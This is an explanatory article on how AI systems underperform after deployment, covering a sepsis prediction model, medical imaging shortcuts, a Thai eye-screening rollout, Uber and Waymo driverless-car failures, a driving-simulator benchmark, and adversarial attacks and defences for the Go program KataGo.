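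Wong and colleagues excluded patients from the scores if they developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count, because the revised model is unreliable in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of the total. Doctors at the four systems could also see the alerts, which may have prompted them to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis. That would have made the model look more accurate, though sepsis rates did not change noticeably after it was introduced.

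In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by running the model without showing its scores to anyone treating patients. They compared the scores from 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts with three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition used for hospital quality reports, 0.89 under the one the model was trained on and 0.85 under the one used for public health surveillance. The patients and scores were identical, so the 0.09 gap between the highest and lowest AUC came entirely from the definition of sepsis. Differing definitions could help explain why Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed so widely about the first version.

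Counting patients instead of alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. In a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the revised model both ways at three hospitals near Boston that had not adapted it. The usual method uses one score per stay. For a patient with sepsis, it is the highest score in the eight hours before the illness began, so a false alarm three days earlier does not count. For other patients, it is the highest score of the whole stay, but half of them went home within five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. This method gave an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alarms for each correct one.

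Tuttle and colleagues then checked, hour by hour, whether the scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, and there were about 24 false alarms for each correct one. When they simulated a common remedy for excessive alerts, muting a patient's alarm for eight hours after it goes off, the AUC fell further, to 0.53. An early false alarm could silence a later correct one. Dutta and colleagues got an AUC of 0.84 for individual predictions over eight hours, possibly because their hospitals had trained the model on local records, although the two groups' methods also differed.

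None of these studies tested whether the revised model saves lives. Dutta and colleagues cite a study in which deaths from sepsis fell after a hospital introduced alerts based on an Epic model, but the hospital may have started to detect milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if the alerts saved no one. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

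### Chest X-rays that revealed the hospital

Image models can also use a hospital's practices as a shortcut. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech and colleagues, 2018) describes a model trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The model had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

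About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH ones, so anyone who could tell where an X-ray came from could make a good guess about pneumonia without looking at the lungs. Giving every Mount Sinai patient a high score and every NIH patient a low one would produce an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues showed that a network could identify the source of more than 99.9% of the X-rays. When they selected training images so that pneumonia was equally common at both places, the advantage on familiar hospitals disappeared.

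During the pandemic, many researchers built models to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays, often taking the positive images from one collection and the negative ones from another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave et al., 2021) found that such models had AUCs above 0.99 on new images from the same collections but below 0.8 on images from other hospitals. The models relied partly on text markers at the edges of the X-rays and on how the patients were positioned. They still did better than chance on images from other hospitals, but much worse than their scores on the original collections suggested.

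### The same model on different computers

Moving a model to a new hospital often means running it on different computers. Developers usually test a model on a single processor, but a hospital or supplier may split it across several to make it faster. In the preprint *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether splitting a model changes its answers. They gave the language model HuatuoGPT2-7B the same ordinary medical questions in a standard set-up and then on two graphics processors, keeping the settings the same.

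| Questions | Number asked | Answers that differed |
|---|---|---|
| American medical exam questions | 14,369 | 24.9% |
| Chinese medical exam questions | 34,253 | 25.8% |
| Questions from a Chinese medical website | 16,407 | 45.8% |

The cause is rounding, as it was in the Patriot's clock. Computers round after each step of a calculation, so the order of the steps can affect the result. If a machine rounds to whole numbers, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, which rounds to 1, for a total of 101. Splitting a model across processors changes the order of a great many additions. The differences are tiny and usually harmless, but they can change the answer when the model's two leading choices are almost tied.

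The two set-ups could give different answers and still be equally accurate overall. The comparison would be easier to interpret with a baseline for how often one set-up disagrees with itself when the test is repeated. The finding covers a single model. In further experiments with other models, Wang and colleagues altered the inputs on purpose to provoke disagreement, so those results do not show how often it would happen in normal use. Still, if a hospital validates a model on one set-up and runs it on another, it has not quite validated the system it uses on patients.

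### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, but treatment works well if doctors find the damage early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and roughly 200 retinal specialists. In the existing screening programme, nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the pictures to a specialist, often in batches covering several weeks. The results usually took another week or two. Google had developed a system that could assess a photograph within minutes. It had matched specialists in an earlier test on Thai patients, but that test used only photographs clear enough to assess.

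Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand. Some nurses looked forward to using the system to support their own judgement, which doctors tended to dismiss. But the system rejected any photograph below a certain quality, and MIT Technology Review reported in 2020 that it rejected more than a fifth of all photographs. The nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or paid time off.

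To cope, nurses retook or edited photographs, which sometimes wasted time. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because of the trouble a referral could cause, according to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*. The system also had to upload each photograph to remote computers. At one clinic with a slow connection, staff could screen only ten patients in the first two hours, though patients had been waiting since 6 a.m.

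Two years later, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) reported much better results in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*. Among 7,651 patients in the national screening programme, the system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening damage. It detected 91.4% of the patients who had it and correctly cleared 95.4% of those who did not.

The two papers describe the same period, so the difference in their findings can't be explained by Google fixing the problems in between. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues enrolled their patients between December 2018 and March 2020, and Beede and colleagues did their fieldwork alongside a prospective study of the system's accuracy. The papers largely answer different questions. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues measured how often the system's assessment was right, while Beede and colleagues studied what happened to the patients and nurses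 who used it.

A system can be accurate on the photographs it grades and still leave many patients without an answer. Suppose a clinic screens 100 people, and the system rejects the photographs of 20 and is correct for about 94.7% of the other 80. About 76 people get a correct answer, four get a wrong one, and 20 get an appointment somewhere else. The accuracy study counted 2,412 referrals, or 31.5% of patients, but that total combines people with eye disease, people with poor eyesight and people whose photographs were ungradable.

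As a safeguard, a regional specialist also checked every photograph in the study. This protected patients from the system's mistakes, but it took up specialists' time, which the programme was short of. A health ministry cannot tell from the results how the clinics would manage without those checks.

### The model or the clinic

A rejected photograph counts as a failure of the model only if a specialist could have read it. In that case, the system is at fault or its quality threshold is too strict. If a specialist could not read the photograph either, a better model will not help, and the clinic needs a darker room, a better camera or more training for whoever takes the pictures. The nurses believed that some rejected photographs showed healthy eyes, which suggests that the threshold was too strict. However, most of them said they could not judge how severe the disease was, so a specialist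 would have to check the photographs.

An American study of eye screening suggests that image quality depends a lot on the photographer. MDedge reports that 42.5% of photographs from primary care clinics were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics. The specialty clinics had a photographer trained in eye imaging, while medical assistants took the pictures in primary care. Patients may also have differed between the two settings, but the gap is large enough to give a clinic good reason to train its staff before replacing its software.

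The slow uploads in Thailand would have kept patients waiting even if the model had been perfect. The causes of the sepsis alarm's problems are harder to separate. The original model failed to warn doctors before they suspected sepsis, and no change to the ward's routine would have fixed that. The large number of false alarms comes partly from the model and partly from the rarity of the disease. Muting the alarm for eight hours is a workflow decision, but in the simulation it removed most of the model's remaining ability to tell patients apart. A hospital that tests only the scores would miss this effect, so it needs to test the alarm with the muting rule switched on.

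## Driverless cars and the road conditions they are built for

A company that runs driverless cars can choose which streets they use and keep them in the depot during a storm. The roads, places, speeds and weather it chooses make up the cars' *operational design domain*. The term entered US federal policy in 2016, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The report is about a death in Tempe, Arizona, where Uber was testing cars with a narrow domain.

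Before an Uber car could drive itself along a route, employees drove the route by hand while sensors recorded the lane markings, kerbs, signals and buildings. The software then checked the car's position by matching what the sensors detected against this map, and it would not start anywhere off the map. Uber also limited self-driving to 45 miles per hour and prohibited it on highways and in heavy rain or snow, but allowed it in the dark. The person in the driver's seat, rather than the software, had to enforce the weather rules.

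Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. In late 2025 its Atlanta service covered 65 square miles, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). When the software can't determine what it has detected, the car can send a question to one of Waymo's remote assistance agents. The software resumes driving once it receives the answer.

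All these limits make the task easier. With a map, the software does not have to work out where the lanes run, and a rule against driving in snow means it never has to find buried lane markings. But limits on roads and weather do not control what else happens on those roads. A pedestrian can still cross anywhere, and a power cut can put out every traffic light in a district.

### The Tempe crash

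At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe at a point with no crosswalk. The road was dry and lit, and the car was on a mapped route and within its speed limit, so the crash happened inside the car's operational design domain, the conditions it was designed to drive in.

The software predicted where an object would go from its goal and its tracking history, which was the object's earlier positions. The goal depended on what the object was and where it was. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane had the goal of continuing along the lane. If the software changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's tracking history. An object classified as "other" had no goal either, so the software treated it as standing still.

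The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. Most of the classifications came from the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | Not in the car's way | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
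| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency; braking held back for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Gradual slowdown begins and an alarm sounds |
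| 0.02 | | | The operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her sideways movement, which would have shown that she was walking into the car's lane. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross. It assigned no goal, such as crossing the road, to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it could predict their crossing only after classifying them as pedestrians for long enough to measure their movement.

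Some simple arithmetic shows what the confusion cost. To stop from speed v within a distance d, a car needs a steady deceleration of

v²/(2d).

The car was travelling at 20 metres per second and was about 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact. To stop in time, it needed to decelerate at 20²/(2 × 74), or about 2.7 metres per second squared, which is fairly ordinary braking. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it had about 22 metres left and needed roughly 8.4 metres per second squared, but Uber's software limited braking to 7. Police estimated that the car could brake at about 9 on that road, so full braking at that moment might still have greatly reduced the impact speed.

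Uber had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to, so in an emergency the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It didn't alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Hard braking couldn't prevent this collision, so the car only began to slow down. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking system.

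The operator was the remaining safeguard. She had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor management of risk as a contributing cause. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. According to Fortune (2019), Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash.

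Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, and to brake even when it could not avoid a collision. The company told the NTSB that the new software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber made this estimate already knowing the details of the crash.

### Stopped school buses

Waymo's cars have no operator on board to take over. When Waymo finds a safety defect, it files a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety. It then usually updates the software or sets new limits on where the cars may go. Waymo itself writes the explanations in these reports.

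All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains why its cars sometimes stopped for these buses and then drove on. It had programmed the cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", including school buses. This caused no such trouble until an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. A car waiting behind a bus could now calculate that it was in the bus's way and pull out past the stop arm. Getting out of a bus's way usually helps the bus driver, but not when children are getting off.

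The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo installed software that makes the cars prioritize staying stopped over clearing the way. The company knew of 12 citations for the fault and no collisions. Its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the cars now did better than human drivers around school buses.

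The August release probably doesn't explain every case. Atlanta's schools counted six going back to May. Austin's school district reported a twentieth case after the fix, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. In another Austin case, on 12 January 2026, the software at first did what Waymo intended. The car stopped and sent an agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The NTSB found that the agent answered "No" and the car drove past the bus. Human drivers also passed the bus, bringing the total to six vehicles.

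On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations it knew of had happened after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, The Straits Times reported in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. These statements could both be true if later changes solved the problem, but Waymo's cars may also have committed violations that were never cited.

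### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars occasionally ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and so many asked at once that the answers came late. Cars waiting in the road added to the traffic jams.

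A hypothetical example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 1,000 cars each send a request every 100 minutes, and an agent needs one minute to answer. Ten requests arrive each minute, which 20 agents can easily handle. If a power cut makes each car send a request every ten minutes, 100 requests arrive each minute, but the agents can still answer only 20. After ten minutes, 800 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 40 minutes. The power cut made all the cars need help at once, much as Ariane 5's flight path shut down both of the rocket's measuring units.

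Some robotaxis also blocked others, according to a post at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, so clearing the streets could mean moving them in a particular order. That is hard for a company that handles each car separately. Waymo told its fleet to pull over and brought the cars back in waves. It later announced an update to let the cars cross dark junctions "more decisively" and a revision of its emergency procedures, Smart Cities Dive reported.

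Fewer requests for help would shorten the queue, but the cars would also get less help when they were wrong. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, who studies automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called for regulators to go further and require proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

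### Floodwater and closed freeway lanes

During heavy rain in San Antonio on 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40-mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it slowed down and drove in, which would have been a sensible response to a puddle. Salado Creek swept the car away, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WSOC-TV's *Recall alert* (2026).

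Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that the interim remedy narrowed the operational design domain, the conditions in which the cars are meant to drive, without changing how they respond to water. Waymo used weather rules and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood, which depends on forecasting where the water will be. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

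Waymo had only recently added freeways to the domain, opening them to the public in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that a Waymo engineering director mentioned construction and police activity as things that could differ there. Both caused problems within a year of the opening.

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes under construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding another hazard. The second failure resembles the school bus fault because a rule that was reasonable on its own overrode a more important one. Waymo stopped freeway driving, updated the software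 to give construction zones higher priority and to slow down in them, and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

Despite the remedy, eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, which cites the motoring site Carscoops. Waymo tightened its operating limits on 6 November, but three more cars entered closed lanes three days later. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then halted freeway service across the country and filed another recall on 19 November. It was still working on the remedy the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

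A second recall filed that day concerned police hand signals. In May a Waymo car had correctly stopped for an officer directing traffic. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors, the software discarded the officer's instruction, and the car moved off and hit another vehicle. Uber's software had similarly discarded Herzberg's tracking history. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November.

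### The safety record

Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about 2 million a week, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The company claims that its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. NPR notes that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer.

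The main peer-reviewed comparison, by Waymo's own researchers, also found large reductions in injury crashes (Kusano et al., 2025, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*). The researchers used human crashes on surface streets in the same areas as their baseline, because a national average mixes city streets with freeways and country roads. They also adjusted for where within those areas the cars drove.

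Some differences between Waymo's driving and people's are hard to remove from a comparison of their crash rates. Waymo can withdraw its cars in bad weather, while many people have to drive to work. People also fail to report many minor crashes to the police, so researchers raise the human figures by an estimate, which makes Waymo look better. Insurance claims avoid some of that problem, and a study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo also found large reductions in claims. The human average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, but someone choosing between a robotaxi and a taxi needs a comparison with sober professional drivers.

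These objections could change the size of the advantage without removing it. If the human baseline were twice as high as it should be, the cars' crash rate would be 18% of the corrected baseline instead of 9%, and the reduction would be 82% instead of 91%. The baseline would have to be about eleven times too high to cancel the reduction. Deaths are too rare for the miles driven so far to show whether the cars reduce them.

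The 91% figure is based overwhelmingly on miles driven on roads other than freeways. Waymo was already quoting it on the day it opened freeways to the public, according to CBS News' *Waymo robotaxis begin using freeways in San Francisco Bay Area*. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the cars drive safely on freeways, and the freeway failures do little to discredit it.

A fleet can be safer than people on average and much worse in one rare condition. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles everywhere. A fleet has 1 on ordinary roads and 200 in closed construction lanes, which make up 0.1% of its miles. Its overall rate is

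0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 200 ≈ 1.2,

which is 70% lower than the human rate, even though the fleet is fifty times worse in the closed lanes. If the company expanded and such lanes came to more than about 1.5% of its miles, the fleet would be more dangerous than people overall, with no change in its software. In practice a company can watch for this. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, while its crash rate per million miles was falling.

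Crash rates also leave out mistakes that don't cause a collision. Waymo reports no collisions from the school bus fault or the closed lanes in the autumn, so those cases don't raise the rate, however close a child or a road worker was. Because Waymo's cars share software, many of them can make the same mistake. Most human drivers notice a row of cones, and one driver missing it doesn't make others miss it, but seven Waymo cars drove through cones on the same day.

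### Elephants and painted walls in a simulator

Simulators let researchers test driverless cars on events that are rare on real roads, such as an elephant crossing. Prada reported in Vice in April 2026, in *Why Researchers Are Making Self-Driving Cars Run Over Elephants*, that the performance of autonomous cars had dropped by 22.8% in unfamiliar conditions, and that some had driven into a wall painted to look like a road.

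*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), the paper behind the article, is more limited. It tested seven research models in CARLA, a driving simulator. It did not test any commercial robotaxis, and it does not claim that the scores carry over to real roads.

Their test has 100 pairs of short routes, averaging 219 metres. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA situation, such as a pedestrian stepping out. The other has the same road, traffic and destination, but the researchers change one thing, for example by replacing the pedestrian with an animal. Any difference in score should therefore come from that change. The table gives the share of routes each model completed successfully, averaged over three runs.

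| Model | Standard routes | Altered routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |
| Handwritten rules | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% |

The 22.8% in the headlines is the average of the seven relative changes. In percentage points, the average drop is 15. The program in the last row gets the position of every object directly from the simulator, and the researchers extended its rules to cover the new situations. Its score shows that the altered routes are drivable, but it is not evidence that handwritten rules cope better with surprises.

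The researchers looked more closely at the four best learned models, using a score out of 100 that combines success with driving quality. The elephants belong to a group of tests that changed only the appearance of something the models had to slow down or stop for. The models did fairly well in these tests, and their score fell by an average of 7.2%. They were more likely to react correctly to animals with long, visible legs, such as deer, than to pigs or crocodiles.

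The models lost the most, 53.6% on average, when they had to do something they had rarely practised, such as stopping and waiting at a completely blocked road. All four fell from about 100 to zero at the wall. The picture of a road on it fooled some of them, but it can't fully explain the failures, because one of the walls showed only bricks and TransFuser++ also had lidar, which a picture should not fool.

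The models had learned to react to particular objects from the CARLA simulator instead of checking whether the road was clear. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 at construction sites with the usual cones. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones but left the large warning sign in the road, the model scored zero, even though the simulator gave it the sign's exact position.

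## A superhuman Go program that loses to unusual play

KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go better than any person, learned from about 57 million games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that beats KataGo almost every time, even though human amateurs can beat that opponent.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty. A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it against good play, and dead if its owner cannot save it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

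### How KataGo learns

KataGo's neural network gives two outputs for any position: a probability for each possible next move, and an estimate of who will win. Before it plays, KataGo also searches ahead by building a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Each addition is a *visit*. At its own turns in the tree, the search follows the move with the highest value of

V + αp√N/(1 + n).

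Here V is the average estimate for the positions the search has examined after that move, p is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of visits to it, N is the total number of visits to all moves from the same position, and α is a constant. With α = 1 and N = 1,600, an untried move with a probability of 0.1 gets a bonus of 4, while one with a probability of 0.001 gets 0.04. The search may therefore rarely explore a good move if the network gives it a low probability.

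KataGo trains its network by playing against itself. It then adjusts the network's probabilities towards the moves the search preferred, and its estimates towards the actual results. The improved network plays the next games.

Both players in self-play games have the same weaknesses. If neither builds a certain shape, or neither can punish a mistake in handling it, the mistake does not affect the result and training does not correct it. In theory, an idealised form of self-play ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training did not get that far. An opponent who plays strangely but legally causes a covariate shift, because the positions are new while the rules and the right answers stay the same.

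### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

During a game, the attacking program could only place stones or pass, like any player. In its search, it could run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained by playing fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It would have learned little from losing every game, so Wang and colleagues started it against an early, weak version that didn't use search. Whenever it won often enough, they switched to a stronger version or a deeper search.

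A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first attacker exploited this. It left stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed before capturing them, so under the computer rules that territory did not count. Human players would have agreed to remove those stones, but KataGo had trained under the computer rules. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing too early and trained another attacker, which learned to capture groups of KataGo's stones that formed a ring.

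In a typical game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. Around move 20, the attacker builds a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with stones that eventually join into a ring. Over more than 100 moves, the attacker surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could still save it with moves that someone who had played for a few months might find, but it plays elsewhere and loses the whole ring. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

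| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Without search, KataGo is about as good as a weak professional, and the researchers estimate that it is superhuman beyond 128 visits. The last row covers only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%. At ten million visits, one move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, so deeper search is not a practical fix.

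More search helps KataGo, but it can still lose. Given ten positions in which it had missed its last chance to win at 1,600 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight at 500,000 visits. In five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move at a billion. An attacker that trains against deeper search seems to learn to set longer traps. When KataGo used 1,600 visits, an earlier attacker's captures came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to escape. For the final attacker against ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves.

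Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker is bad at Go. A novice on the research team beat it in two games, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It also played more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS, an online Go server, and ended up with a novice's rank.

### Average and worst-case performance

The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but the attacker loses to amateurs. Giving each player a single rating cannot describe these results, because in a rating system a player who beats a strong opponent should also beat a weak one.

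*Average-case performance* is how well a system does over the conditions it usually meets, and *worst-case performance* is how well it does in the conditions that suit it least. If opponent i plays a share pᵢ of the games and KataGo beats that opponent with probability wᵢ, then

average = Σ pᵢwᵢ and worst case = min wᵢ.

Suppose KataGo wins 99.9% of its games against ordinary players and 3% against the attacker, which plays one game in 10,000. The attacker barely lowers KataGo's average win rate, which is 99.89%, but the worst-case win rate is 3%. The average is a reasonable guide as long as the attacker stays rare. But unlike a power cut that affects a robotaxi, an opponent can look for KataGo's weaknesses and use the same trick in every game.

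*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging a system's worst-case performance against what people can do. It calls a system "human-robust" if there is no moment at which a person of ordinary skill could take over and reliably get a substantially better result. KataGo fails this test because an amateur could take over and save the ring by capturing the small group inside it.

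### A human player and other Go programs

Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the research team, studied the attacker's games and used its strategy without a computer's help. He built a small group for the program to surround, encircled the program's surrounding stones, and secured enough of the rest of the board that capturing those stones would win the game. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, a version of KataGo that someone else had set up. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

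Other Go programs share the weakness, but the attacking program rarely beat them. Without further training, it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, both of which are also superhuman. It was still predicting KataGo's replies, and these opponents often replied differently. People can adjust to a different opponent, and Pelrine beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Others have used rings to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

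### Three defences

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting about 0.08% of the self-play games from hand-picked positions with rings. By May 2023, the original attacker rarely beat the newest network. After further training against the improved networks, the attacker won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. The last column of the table compares the total computing used to produce each attacker with the total used to produce the network it attacked.

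| Defence | New attacker's method | KataGo's visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Same | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Same, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a very small group inside | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Same | Long ring ("atari") | 512 | 81% | 5% |
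| Same | Long ring ("atari") | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Transformer network | Ring with several small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, which does not require a ring, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. KataGo must then capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the move, so one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network's input marks the moves that this rule forbids.

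After Wu added positions from the gift attack and one of the ring attacks to KataGo's training, the gift attacker's win rate fell from 91% to zero at 512 visits, and the ring attacker's fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. The researchers then trained the attacker that uses the larger ring. KataGo had again learned to handle the attacks in its training but remained vulnerable to a new one.

For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo against an attacker, trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. Each new KataGo learned to beat the earlier attackers, but the ninth attacker could still beat the final version. The researchers also trained another attacker that took no part in these rounds, whose games are on the project's website under *Iterated adversarial training*. It first gets KataGo to form pairs of stones with a two-point gap between them,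 normally a strong shape, and these become part of a large ring. It rarely wins once KataGo searches more deeply, so the defence gave some protection. But the defence also weakened KataGo's play, as the original version won 66% of its games against the hardened one at 4,096 visits.

The third defence tested a theory about why the attack works. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local way to judge groups that fails on large ones. The researchers trained a Go program with a transformer, a design that can directly relate distant parts of the board. The original attacker, with no further training, won 2.5% of its games against this program at 512 visits, and a retrained one won 78% at 65,536. Convolution therefore cannot be the only cause. The result is weaker evidence of how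 little computing the attack needs, because the transformer had little training and the attacker had used almost five times as much computing in total.

Tseng and colleagues report that ResTNet, another group's network that combines the two designs, handled ring positions better but was still vulnerable. They did not test the larger and stronger networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024.

### A missing concept or a gap in one

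A comment on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes two possibilities. KataGo may almost have the right concept of a living group, with one or two bugs that more training could remove, or it may have so many errors that a new attacker can always find another. A stronger version of the second view is that KataGo never had the concept, only patterns that usually give the right answer in games between good players.

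People have gaps too. In a well-known optical illusion, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, but nobody concludes from this that people have no concept of length. People can also measure the lines with a ruler. KataGo's nearest equivalent is its search, which corrected many of its mistakes about rings but not all of them.

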